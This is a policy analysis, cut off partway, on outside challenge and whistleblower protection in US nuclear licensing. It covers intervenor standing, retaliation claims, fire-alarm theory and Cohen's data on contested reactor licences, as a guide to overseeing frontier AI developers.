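# Outside Challenge and Whistleblower Protection in the Oversight of AI Developers

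## Four ways to challenge a hazardous industry

Outside challenge and whistleblower protection are two ways of checking a company's claim that its dangerous work is safe. In an outside challenge, people who do not work for the company, such as neighbours, local governments or campaign groups, dispute the claim before a regulator or a court. Whistleblower protection limits what an employer may do to a current or former worker who reports a danger or a breach of the law. The US nuclear industry has been subject to both for decades. More recently, legislators have begun to debate how much of each should apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

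The case for both outside challenge and whistleblower protection starts with the fact that a company knows more about its own hazards than anyone outside it. A company that runs a reactor has the test results, the incident logs and the technicians who know which parts worry them. The regulator sees what the company submits and what its own inspectors find, and the public usually sees less than that. Experienced inspectors narrow the gap, if the regulator can keep them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has been losing staff faster than usual, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

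Other agencies rely on insiders for the same reason. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, argues that bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission would never have uncovered the full extent of misconduct through their own investigations. She reports that whistleblower tips account for around 70% of the civil money that the US government recovered in fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. This supports the claim that insiders know things that agencies don't, but because it measures money recovered from fraud, it doesn't show whether tips make anything safer.

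### The four routes

**Intervention as a party.** An intervenor is a person or group that a regulator admits to a proceeding with rights to submit evidence, argue and appeal. In nuclear licensing the Atomic Energy Act obliges the NRC to admit "any person whose interest may be affected". The NRC's rules add a second hurdle. According to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, the petitioner must also bring at least one contention, meaning a specific objection, with facts or expert opinion behind it, that shows a genuine dispute with the applicant on a point that matters to the outcome. (How licensing boards apply this is a subject of its own.)

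Intervenors can bring local knowledge and their own experts, and can read the application with more hostility than a busy regulator might. Unlike people who only write letters, they get a ruling on their objection and a right to challenge the final decision in court. But they work largely from documents that others chose to hand over. A new NRC procedural rule makes this somewhat worse. For proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, it drops the hearing file that NRC staff used to compile and lets participants withhold nonpublic drafts and some internal communications, as the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.

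The Supreme Court's decision in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025) shows how much party status matters. A company wanted to store spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. A Texas state agency sent the NRC critical comments, as did Fasken Land and Minerals, a local business that grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells. Fasken also petitioned to intervene. The NRC denied the petition and licensed the storage company in September 2021. Fasken challenged the denial in one court of appeals and lost in January 2023. Texas and Fasken challenged the licence itself in a different court of appeals and won, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that only a party can ask a court to review the licence, and that only the applicant or a successful intervenor counts as a party. Submitting comments or trying to intervene was not enough. The Court therefore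 did not decide whether the NRC had the power to license the site.

The phrase "whose interest may be affected" refers to standing, the legal right to bring a challenge. The NRC asks petitioners what right they have under the Act to take part, what property, financial or other interest they have at stake, and how the decision could affect that interest. US federal courts apply a related test, requiring people who sue to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could put right. A rancher whose herd grazes beside the site can easily show a stake, but an engineer a thousand miles away who has found a real error in the safety analysis may have none. A hazard that spreads thinly over a whole population may give no one a distinctive stake, even though everyone is exposed.

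A "public intervenor" is often a private group that intervenes on behalf of the public interest. Such a group must still show standing, typically through members who live nearby. In Wisconsin, the public intervenor was a state office. The state created it in 1967 as an independent watchdog inside the Department of Justice, with a duty to protect public rights in water and other natural resources, according to Isthmus' *Watchdogs for Wetlands*. Because of that duty, the office did not need nearby property to have standing, but the legislature could weaken or abolish it. A 1995 budget act moved it to the Department of Natural Resources and took away its power to start or join lawsuits, according to a bill analysis from the Wisconsin Legislature. It could still enter administrative hearings, but only with the approval of a board that the governor and legislative leaders appointed, according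 to another analysis from the Wisconsin Legislature. The next budget act, in 1997, abolished the office.

**Open hearings.** An open hearing is a public proceeding, with a record, in which a company or regulator must answer questions. It requires much less of the people who attend. In a contested NRC case, someone who is not a party may, with the presiding officer's permission, make a spoken or written statement of position, called a "limited appearance", but may not otherwise take part. Most of the information in an open hearing goes from the company and the regulator to the public. Their explanations are on the record, so a journalist or a rival expert can check them later. The audience can't compel a decision on any point it raises.

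The timing of a hearing affects how much it can change. The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing on a new reactor even when nobody contests it. These hearings have been held after the NRC staff's technical review, to confirm that it was adequate, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026). By then a design is expensive to change. In June 2026 the NRC proposed moving the hearing towards the start of the process. That would help with the expense, but the staff would not yet have found much to ask about.

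**Complaints and citizen suits.** Anybody can write to a regulator about a suspected violation. The letter may include useful observations (a smell, a discharge, a photograph), but the regulator generally decides whether to investigate. A citizen suit has more force. It lets a private party go to court to enforce a public law, either against the violator or against a regulator that has neglected a duty. The legislature must have created that right, as Congress did in the Clean Air Act, and the plaintiff needs standing. A plaintiff whose case gets far enough can demand internal documents, and one who wins gets a court order. Complaints and suits both depend on somebody having broken a rule, so a citizen suit can't address a danger that no law forbids.

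**Reports from inside.** A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at their organisation. Workers can supply facts that outsiders would not know to ask for, which the other three routes mostly lack. But they can compel very little, because the manager or regulator who receives the report decides what to do with it. They also risk retaliation, which means dismissal, loss of pay or some other harm imposed because of the report. Whistleblower laws mostly deal with retaliation.

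### A retaliation claim, step by step

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 covers workers at US nuclear sites. Its current text is in the U.S. Code under *Employee protection*. The Department of Labor handles retaliation claims under the *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions* (2011), available in the eCFR, the online federal rulebook. Suppose an engineer at a reactor tells her manager that a backup pump has missed its legally required tests, and the company fires her a month later.

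She first needs a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, recipient and author meet the law's conditions. Hers qualifies because she works for a licence holder and the law protects workers who notify their employer of an alleged violation. It also protects workers who refuse to take part in an illegal practice (provided they have told the employer what is illegal about it), testify before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding, or start or assist a proceeding under the nuclear statutes. The 1978 Senate report in the Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* describes protection for workers who had testified, given evidence or brought suit. Congress did not add workers who simply tell their employer until 1992.

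The engineer does not have to prove that the company skipped the tests, because the violation need only be "alleged". But there must be an alleged "violation", so a worker who reports a danger that breaks no rule fits the list poorly, although a catch-all for assisting "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of the statutes leaves some room for argument.

The engineer has 180 days to file, counted from when the company has both made its decision and told her. The limit was 30 days before 1992, and it still is under the six environmental statutes that share the same rules. She can file by telephone, in any language. If the company never posted the required notice of workers' rights, the deadline does not apply unless the company shows that she knew those rights.

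The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates, will dismiss the complaint unless it makes an initial case that she did something the law protects, the company knew or suspected it, she suffered some harm at work, and the circumstances suggest that her report was a contributing factor in that harm. A contributing factor must have played a part but need not be the main reason. A firing soon after the report can be enough to start an investigation. To win at a hearing, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the harm.

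The company can still escape liability if it demonstrates by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, for example in layoffs it had already planned. That is a heavier burden than "more likely than not", and it is the feature of section 211 that most favours workers. Under environmental statutes such as the Clean Air Act, the worker must prove that the report was a *motivating* factor, and the employer need only show that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway, so she could lose a case that she would have won under section 211.

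If she wins, the remedies are reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and her legal costs. Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and get a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge. Either side can then appeal the judge's decision to a review board, and after that to a federal court of appeals. An objection suspends OSHA's order, but a judge's order to reinstate her takes effect immediately, even if the company appeals, unless the review board finds exceptional circumstances.

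The department is supposed to finish all this within 90 days of the complaint. In 2005 Congress allowed a worker to start over in a federal district court, on 15 days' notice, if a year passes without a final decision and the delay is not due to her bad faith. Most such disputes could also end in a settlement, which the department or its judge must approve. An NRC rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Employee protection* bars settlement terms that would discourage a worker from taking information to the NRC.

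The retaliation claim does not test whether the pump is safe. The U.S. Code deliberately separates the two questions. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation claim is pending, and it may not treat a failed claim as evidence that there is no hazard. The engineer can lose her case even though she is right about the pump, or win it and return to work while the pump remains untested.

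### When does a challenge make anything safer?

A mechanism improves safety only if somebody notices a real hazard, word of it reaches someone with the power to act, and the hazard is corrected sooner than it otherwise would have been. The last condition is the easiest to forget. The engineer's report led to a correction only a few days sooner if a routine inspection would have caught the missed tests the following Tuesday, but it may have prevented an accident if nobody would have looked until the reactor needed the pump. A long hearing, a large damages award or a cancelled project may have other merits, but does not by itself meet these conditions.

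Researchers usually can't observe all three conditions, so they count proxies. Injuries are the closest proxy for what people care about, but employers often record them, and a new reporting law may change what they record. Recorded violations depend on how hard inspectors look, so if complaints bring more inspections, violations can rise at a plant that is becoming safer. The number of corrections a regulator ordered is a closer proxy for the third condition, but researchers still can't tell from it whether the company would have made the corrections anyway or whether they mattered.

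The effect on catastrophes is even harder to measure because they are so rare. Suppose that 50 nuclear plants, roughly the number in the United States, each have a 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of a severe accident in any year. On average, there would be one such accident every 200 years. Even if a whistleblower law halved the risk, the chance of seeing no accident over the next 20 years would rise only from about 90% to about 95%, so the accident record would almost certainly not show whether the law worked. Detecting the effect to the usual statistical standard would take about 46 accidents before the law and 23 after it, or some 9,000 years of observation on each side.

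So most of the statistical evidence concerns smaller, more common events, and using it to predict disasters assumes that the two share causes. Sometimes they do. A maintenance department that skips pump tests, for example, raises the risk of both minor failures and disasters. But an inspector can learn very little about the safety of a reactor core from a drop in the number of sprained ankles.

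## What theory predicts about challenge and reporting

No regulator can watch a hazardous industry all the time, so it must decide how much to look for problems itself and how much to rely on reports from others. Political scientists first studied this choice in the US Congress's oversight of agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called the two approaches "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In police patrols, Congress reads documents, commissions studies, makes field observations and holds hearings, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. With fire alarms, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies and complain when something is wrong.

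Relying on fire alarms, meaning complaints from people outside Congress, takes fewer congressional resources because other people do the monitoring. Congress may therefore still be doing its job even if it does little monitoring itself. Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that an alarm can also work without being raised, because officials who expect a complaint may behave better.

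The analogy with safety regulation is imperfect because Congress can often correct a bad agency decision after someone complains, but nobody can undo a reactor meltdown. To prevent a catastrophe, a warning has to come from someone who can see the danger before it does harm, usually an insider or an outsider with access to internal documents.

### When an alarm is worth believing

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modelled what a legislature can learn from an informed person who may be lying. The legislature must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing whether it improves on current policy. The informed person tells the legislature that the proposal is better or worse than current policy. Somebody else then reveals the truth with probability *v*, in which case a liar pays a penalty *t*. Lying is worthwhile only if it gains the liar more than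 *t* × *v*. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance of exposure is 10%, for example, nobody will tell a lie worth less than $100,000. The legislature still can't be sure the message is true, because a large enough gain would make lying worth the risk, but it can rule out lies that would gain the liar less than that.

Four conditions help a listener learn from a speaker: the speaker faces a penalty for lying, an informed person has visibly given something up to act, the speaker and listener want similar outcomes, and someone may verify the message. The listener learns nothing if all four are missing, but one can often make up for the lack of another. For example, an intervenor in a nuclear case may want a very different outcome from the regulator, but it has paid for lawyers and experts, and the applicant has a strong incentive to expose its mistakes. Lupia and McCubbins recommend using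 this kind of rivalry to get messages verified.

The people who sound alarms may also be biased. Cameron and Gordon describe a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which an agency's clients complain when it wrongly refuses them a benefit but never when it wrongly grants one. In licensing, the client is the company, which will protest if the regulator is too strict. Without outside challengers, there may be nobody to protest if the regulator is too lenient.

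### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wanted to give outsiders a much larger role than raising the alarm. They observed that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can learn to cooperate, so that the company admits problems early and the regulator lets it fix them without a fine. But the same closeness encourages capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Governments can fight capture by limiting officials' discretion, rotating them between posts or giving one agency several industries to cover. These remedies also damage cooperation, since an official who moves on after a year, for example, has little time to earn a company's trust.

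Their solution, "tripartism", adds a public interest group as a third player. The group gets all the information that the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A company that wants a lenient deal must then persuade the group too, and a regulator who overlooks a violation knows that the group can take the company to court. An intervenor before the NRC gets neither the regulator's full information nor the power to prosecute.

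The company might capture the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the seat, so that a group that becomes too lenient can lose it. A group could instead be so hostile that it wants to punish every admitted fault, which would teach the company to stop admitting them. Ayres and Braithwaite also conclude that some capture is desirable, for instance when an industry persuades a needlessly punitive regulator to cooperate. Their argument is theoretical, and they left it to others to find out where it holds.

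### The case against more procedure

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) argues that American lawyers have far too much faith in procedure as a safeguard. Bagley uses "proceduralism" to mean all the formal legal obstacles that an agency must get past before it can act, such as mandatory studies, consultations and court review. These obstacles favor some parties over others. Stricter court review of new regulations, for example, helps whoever has the most to lose from regulation.

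Bagley's main example is the Regulatory Accountability Act, which congressional Republicans promoted in 2017. The bill would have required an oral hearing with cross-examination for high-impact rules, and would have let courts check that the agency had followed each new procedure. Critics on the left objected that it would cripple agencies. Bagley agrees, and asks why they don't also want to remove some of the procedures that agencies already face. He blames two beliefs, that procedure makes agencies legitimate and that it protects them from capture. He calls this story "largely a myth". In his view, procedure can help with both legitimacy and capture, but less directly than lawyers assume, and it can also make both problems worse. An agency with fewer procedural duties would still answer to Congress and the president.

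The argument has spread well beyond law schools to "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. Bagley does not want to abolish procedure, though. *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (Kovacs, 2019) quotes him describing an "optimization problem" between efficiency, legal rights and public accountability.

How far Bagley's argument counts against outside challenge depends on whether a company can operate while a dispute is pending. If the company needs a licence first, hearing rights can protect the public because a slow hearing delays the hazard, though it also delays the benefits. If the company can sell its product until a regulator stops it, the same rights can protect the company, since a slow hearing leaves the product on the market.

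A challenger can also use the threat of delay to win a settlement. Suppose that each month of delay costs an applicant $5 million, and that an intervenor can prolong the case by six months for $300,000 in legal fees (both figures are invented). The applicant should be willing to pay up to $30 million to settle, whether or not the objection has merit. The intervenor might ask for a better cooling system, or for jobs or money, so a settlement is poor evidence that the challenge made anything safer. A rule that screens out unsupported objections weakens the threat, but it may also exclude people who are right and can't afford an expert. Evidence of how much delay hearings cause in practice has to come from the licensing record.

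Critics also object that the groups that intervene may represent very few people. A group with two hundred members and a good lawyer can delay a power station that would serve a million customers, most of whom will never know about the hearing. The members live next to the plant, so they bear more of the risk than the customers but get no more of the electricity. I find this objection strong when the dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, because the whole public should make that judgement. It is much weaker when the dispute is about whether a pump passed its tests, because the answer doesn't depend on how many members the group has.

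### The insider's choice

An insider who knows about a hazard can weigh a report like any other risky decision. She should report if

*p* × *V* + *R* > *q* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that her report gets the hazard corrected, *V* is what that correction is worth to her, *R* is the reward she can expect, *q* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is what retaliation would cost her.

Suppose an engineer holds $2 million of equity in her company, which she would lose if the company fired her. She estimates a 30% chance that she is fired for reporting a problem and a 20% chance that her report gets it corrected. Her expected loss is $600,000, so without a reward she should report only if the correction is worth more than $3 million to her. The table shows how protection, anonymity and rewards change that threshold. All figures are invented.

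| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Loss if it happens | Expected reward | Chance of correction | Correction must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 30% | $2.0m | $0 | 20% | $3.0m |
| Legal protection | 30% | $1.2m | $0 | 20% | $1.8m |
| Anonymity, large team | 5% | $2.0m | $0 | 10% | $1.0m |
| Anonymity, small team | 20% | $2.0m | $0 | 10% | $4.0m |
| Reward | 30% | $2.0m | $0.3m | 20% | $1.5m |

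Legal protection mostly reduces the cost of retaliation. In the table, the engineer has a 50% chance of winning back 80% of her equity, which cuts her average loss from $2 million to $1.2 million. If the prospect of a lawsuit also makes the company less likely to fire her, *q* falls too.

Reporting anonymously lowers a whistleblower's risk of retaliation, but it can also make the hazard less likely to be corrected, because the regulator can't easily ask her follow-up questions. Anonymity hides her identity well in a large team. If only four people knew about the hazard, the company can probably guess who reported it, and she may be worse off than if she had signed her name.

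A reward offsets some of what a worker expects to lose by reporting. In the table, the reward is a 10% chance of $3 million, or $300,000 on average. An expected reward above $600,000 would make reporting worthwhile even for a worker who didn't care about the hazard. Schemes that pay a share of the fine offer nothing to a worker who has found a danger that breaks no rule. How strongly real workers respond to money is an empirical question.

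Even with these measures, *V* is still the value of the correction to the engineer. An accident might cost the public $1 billion, but she would bear only a small share of that, so she may sensibly stay silent when the public would want her to speak. She may also hope that a colleague will take the risk instead. Cameron and Gordon describe the same free-riding among voters, each of whom would benefit if someone else monitored the politicians.

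The danger to the engineer is useful in one way, because under Lupia and McCubbins's second condition a regulator can learn from her willingness to risk $2 million. As protection reduces the risk of reporting, the regulator should expect more reports but infer a little less from each one.

### Intimidation, and why a regulator might blur its triggers

The table treats the chance of retaliation as fixed, but the company can choose it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an agent, such as a company, that can credibly threaten an insider before she decides whether to report. The company sees whether the regulator intervenes, but it doesn't see the report.

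Suppose the regulator inspects whenever the insider reports a hazard and never otherwise. The company can threaten to fire her if inspectors come. If the threat works, she stays silent, no inspectors come, and the company never has to fire anyone.

If the regulator also inspects 20% of the projects it has heard nothing about, silence no longer guarantees the insider's safety, and a report raises her risk of dismissal by 80 percentage points instead of 100. The company would need a threat 25% harsher to deter her as strongly as before. It would also have to carry out the threat against a loyal employee in one out of five projects where nobody reported, or reveal that it was bluffing. Firing good engineers is expensive, so at some point the company gives up on the threat.

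A regulator can also obscure whether anyone has reported by leaving some reports without a visible response. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's general result is that a regulator who responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them. But ignoring a report of a serious hazard is dangerous, and random extra inspections achieve some of the same effect without that danger. McCubbins and Schwartz called such inspections "police patrols" and presented "fire alarms" as a cheap alternative. When a company can intimidate its staff, however, employees may not raise the alarm unless there are also patrols.

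### How much one report should count for

Even an honest insider can be wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of projects have a serious hidden hazard, and that an insider reports 60% of the hazardous projects and 5% of the others. The same arithmetic applies to any rare hazard.

Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are hazardous and 980 are safe. Insiders report 12 of the hazardous projects and 49 of the safe ones, so the regulator receives 61 reports, of which 12, or about 20%, are right. Most reports are false alarms because safe projects far outnumber hazardous ones, even though insiders are twelve times as likely to report a hazardous project as a safe one.

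A report that is right 20% of the time can still be very useful. If the regulator inspects all 61 reported projects, it finds 12 hazards, whereas 61 random inspections would find about one. Following up makes sense if an inspection costs less than a fifth of the harm that finding a hazard would prevent. Eight of the other 939 projects are also hazardous, so the regulator should stay alert to those too.

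Rewards or easier reporting could help the regulator catch more hazards but could also produce more false alarms. If insiders reported 80% of hazardous projects and 15% of safe ones, the regulator would catch 16 hazards instead of 12, but it would have to investigate 163 reports, of which only about 10% would be right. Cameron and Gordon call this danger "crying wolf", where a listener who hears too many marginal alarms starts to ignore them all.

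A second report helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose that two insiders on each project make up their minds separately, at the original rates. Both will report about 7.2 of the 20 hazardous projects (60% of 60%) and about 2.5 of the 980 safe ones (5% of 5%). When two reports arrive, then, they are right about 75% of the time. But if the regulator knows that two people were equally well placed to report and only one did, the lone report is right only about 9% of the time, because the other person's silence is evidence too. (It is weaker evidence if that person was afraid.)

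Two insiders' reports can easily fail to be independent. If both insiders relied on the same faulty test, the second might repeat half of the first one's false alarms. When both reported a problem, they would then be right about 23% of the time, hardly better than a single report. An investigator should therefore ask how each person learned of the problem before giving weight to the number of reports.

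Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, found a more troubling way for multiple reports to fail. They modelled a boss who can abuse several subordinates and faces a punishment much larger than the benefit of the crime. Such a boss has reason to avoid creating a second victim who could back up the first. Knowing this, a real victim expects to be the only accuser and becomes reluctant to report. In the worst case, reports carry almost no information and crime is common. One of their remedies is a lighter punishment. In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020), they found the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one unspecified offence. The result matters more when each insider sees a different violation. Two engineers who have seen the same untested pump are in a better position,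 because each can expect the other to know about it.

### Predictions that data can test

If outside challenge works by bringing new information, challengers should win more safety corrections when they have access to internal documents and their own experts, and those corrections should concern problems the regulator's staff had missed. If challengers mainly use the threat of delay to extract concessions, their objections should cluster where delay is most expensive, regardless of the hazard, and many should settle before anyone rules on the evidence. Tripartism implies that regulators will let fewer violations pass when an outside group can prosecute those violations itself.

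The decision model's predictions for insiders depend on why they stay silent. If they fear retaliation, stronger protection should bring more reports, especially from people with a lot to lose. If they think nothing will happen, protection will do little, and reports should rise after a regulator visibly fixes something. Rewards should bring in more reports, but investigators should confirm a smaller share unless the scheme filters out weak ones.

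Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model implies that random inspections will increase reporting at companies that intimidate their staff. The effect would be hard to see in the number of reports, because a company that expects its workers to speak up may fix its hazards first, leaving less to report. A test would need to compare reports with a separate measure of danger, such as what inspectors find at randomly chosen sites.

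## Contested hearings in nuclear licensing

Nuclear licensing is a good place to test what theory predicts about outside challenge, because people have contested US reactor licences since the 1950s and the licensing boards that hear their objections publish their reasons. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act provides for two kinds of hearing. In a contested hearing, an outsider with a stake in the licence disputes it before a board. A mandatory hearing is held on every application to build a reactor, even if nobody objects.

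### From notice to court

The timetable for contested hearings changed for cases announced on or after 3 December 2026. Nearly all the evidence comes from cases under the older rules. Under those rules, a case began when NRC staff accepted an application for review and published a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Outsiders then usually had 60 days to file a petition showing their standing and setting out their contentions.

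Licensing boards generally presume that anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a reactor has standing to contest its licence. A board could also choose to admit someone without standing, such as a distant expert. But boards had done so only twice since 2004, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to rewrite the hearing rules. One of those petitioners turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other case the five commissioners who head the agency overruled the board.

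The NRC's rule on contentions, 10 CFR 2.309, sets six tests for an objection. The petitioner must state it specifically, explain its basis, support it, show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding, show that it matters to the outcome, and identify the part of the application she disputes or the required material it leaves out. To take an invented example, "The evacuation plan is unsafe" would fail, but "The plan assumes that the peninsula empties in four hours, but the attached traffic study finds that it takes nine on a summer weekend" might pass. She can't argue that an NRC regulation is itself too weak unless she first obtains a waiver.

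The applicant and the NRC staff had 25 days to answer, the petitioner had 7 days to reply, and the board had 45 days to rule. With the original 60 days, the rules allowed 137 days from the notice to a decision on admission. The NRC reports that boards took about three and a half months on average to rule on a contention after receiving it, compared with the 77 days the rules allowed. A typical petitioner therefore waited about 165 days from the notice.

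Boards generally waited for the NRC staff to finish their technical review before starting the hearing. Both sides then filed written testimony, rebuttals, and suggested questions for the board. The three board members, who combine legal and technical expertise, questioned the witnesses themselves, and a party needed permission to cross-examine. The applicant had the burden of proof. The NRC's model schedule allowed about nine months for this phase, but on average it took substantially longer.

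The losing side had 25 days to ask the Commission to review the decision, and could then go to a federal court of appeals. Only parties can appeal to the court, as the Supreme Court confirmed in the Texas storage case. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025), the Court relied on the wording of the statute on these appeals, which refers to a "party aggrieved", while the general statute on agency procedure refers to a "person". The Court took the difference to be deliberate.

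A contested hearing can hold up a new power reactor, because the NRC can't license one until the board has decided any admitted contentions. But the NRC can approve the transfer of a licence, or an amendment that raises no significant hazard, while the dispute continues. An intervenor can therefore threaten someone who wants to build a reactor with delay, but has much less leverage over someone who wants to change a minor operating limit.

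### What intervenors asked for and what they got

The most useful count of results dates from 1979, when Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* examined 116 reactor units whose owners had applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. It excluded units that duplicated another at the same site. Of the 92 cases that had ended before 1977, 18% had no intervenor and 33% had a "major" one, meaning a well-funded group. In many of the others, the intervenors were neighbours who mostly watched.

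Cohen sorted the objections into six kinds and recorded the final outcome of each objection. She also estimated how many months longer a case took when each kind was raised, controlling for the year of the application.

| Kind of objection | Rulings | Against intervenors | Difference in licensing time, months (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the environmental review | 25 | 21 | +6.4 (3.4) |
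| Technical environmental issues, such as cooling | 22 | 14 | −2.2 (2.9) |
| Safety in normal operation | 24 | 20 | +0.5 (3.3) |
| Accidents | 18 | 18 | +11.2 (3.5) |
| Quality assurance, evacuation and security | 14 | 14 | +7.1 (3.2) |
| Conduct of the hearing | 40 | 21 | −3.7 (2.9) |

Intervenors lost about three-quarters of the time. On the three kinds of safety objection they won 4 of 56 rulings, and all four were orders for monitoring or tests. They lost every accident objection because the boards held that the subject was "generic", meaning it concerned reactors in general and belonged in a rulemaking. Cohen concluded that intervenors had a negligible effect on the design of the plants whose licences they contested.

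Challengers could win a major ruling without changing the plant. At Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that the regulator had to consider whether energy conservation would make the reactor unnecessary. The licensing board refused, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until 1975, reversed that decision. The board still approved the reactor, reasoning that the utility could close older plants if demand was lower than expected. Shortly afterwards, the utility postponed construction by a year because demand had fallen short.

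The cost of taking part probably explains some of the losses. A full intervention cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at 1970s prices. In the licensing of Duke Power's Catawba plant, the Carolina Environmental Study Group had no lawyer. It agreed to submit its evidence in writing at a shortened hearing, then asked the board to take "official notice" of some technical articles, which is allowed only for generally accepted facts. The board refused, so the group could not present any of the information it had collected on radiation, and the decision is not evidence of whether that information was right.

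But intervenors could also file far more issues than they could support. For McGuire, another Duke plant, the same group listed 223 issues, and the board allowed about a dozen. A regulator can't hold a hearing on 223 issues for every reactor, and probably not all of them deserved one.

The table also leaves out what intervenors achieved beyond individual cases. Many objected to the emergency core cooling system, which floods the reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. They lost in the licensing cases, but their objections contributed to new AEC rules on emergency cooling for all commercial reactors. Critics inside the AEC were pressing the same point, so the intervenors deserve only part of the credit. By 1978 the regulator had ordered only two major safety changes to existing plants, and one was to emergency cooling. Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor rather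 than pay for that change. The intervenors' largest effect on reactor safety may therefore have come from objections that Cohen's table records as defeats.

Some officials thought intervenors had helped in individual cases too. In 1974 the chairman of an AEC appeal board wrote that many of the substantial issues boards had examined "were raised in the first instance by an intervenor". He did not say how many issues intervenors had raised first, or how many of those led to a change. People could also contribute without becoming parties. While the regulator was reviewing the Hope Creek site in New Jersey, a member of the public pointed out that ships carrying liquefied natural gas often passed it, which caused some concern during licensing.

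### How much delay did intervenors cause?

The average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 months for those filed in 1970. The nuclear industry's supporters blamed intervenors. Of the cases with major intervenors, 94% had a lot of procedural argument, but Cohen found no sign that this lengthened licensing, as it should have if intervenors were simply stalling. She estimated that cases with such argument took 3.7 months less, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

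Accident objections were associated with an extra 11 months, even though the boards never upheld one. Cohen attributes this to the regulator's staff, who were unsure about accident safety and reviewed a plant more carefully when somebody raised the subject. The boards could have refused to discuss these questions, but often heard them before ruling that they were generic.

The estimate does not prove that the objections caused the delay. A reactor with an awkward cooling system would probably take longer to review and also attract more objections, in which case the design accounts for part of the 11 months. Extra scrutiny is also only valuable if it finds something, yet a year of a staff member's time costs the applicant the same whether it uncovers a fault or confirms that the plant is safe.

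The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of delay cost $3.6 million, about a third of 1% of the cost of building the plant. At that rate, an eleven-month delay would cost roughly $40 million, or nearly 4%. Other studies put the monthly cost at about two-thirds of 1%, although a RAND report found that permit time probably did not have a significant influence on a plant's cost.

Uncontested applications were slow as well. For applications filed in 1970, Cohen's figures give an average of 30 months for five uncontested plants and 40 months for six contested ones. So about two-thirds of the increase since 1966 occurred even without an opponent. At Forked River in New Jersey, which nobody contested, the regulator took 26 months just to assemble a licensing board. One of the contested plants, Limerick in Pennsylvania, took 51 months, mainly because a river commission had to approve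 its cooling water.

Intervenors did slow some uncontested cases indirectly. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced the AEC to carry out full environmental reviews, including for plants already under construction, and the resulting backlog delayed all applicants. Later, the Tennessee Valley Authority's Hartsville plant waited 32 months for its permit, although it had no private opponents. Congress's auditors thought about seven of those months were unnecessary. About three months came from a suspension of all permits after opponents of other plants won in court. Much of the rest came from the NRC's own slowness, such as the 33 days it took to publish a short notice.

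There is therefore only limited support for the prediction that delay is used to bargain. Contested cases took longer, but the extra time was associated with arguments about accidents rather than with procedural manoeuvres. Cohen's figures can't show whether applicants made private concessions to avoid a hearing.

### Oyster Creek

In a more recent case, an intervenor lost the ruling but the applicant still changed its plans. Oyster Creek, a reactor near the New Jersey shore, started running in 1969. In 2005 its operator, AmerGen, applied to run it for another 20 years. The reactor sat inside a drywell, a steel shell meant to contain steam and radioactive material in an accident. In the 1980s the plant's owner had discovered that water was corroding the lower part of the shell, where it stood against a bed of sand. Workers removed the sand and coated the steel in the early 1990s.

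Six citizens' groups petitioned for a hearing, contending that AmerGen's application lacked a plan to keep measuring the thickness of the steel in the old sand bed. This was a contention of omission, an objection that something required is missing. A board admitted it in February 2006.

AmerGen then promised to take measurements, so the board dismissed the contention as moot but allowed the groups to file a new one. They filed a contention of adequacy, arguing that AmerGen planned to measure too rarely to be sure of catching further corrosion before the shell became too thin. The board admitted that contention in October 2006. By the time of the hearing in September 2007, AmerGen had moved from measuring every ten years to every four.

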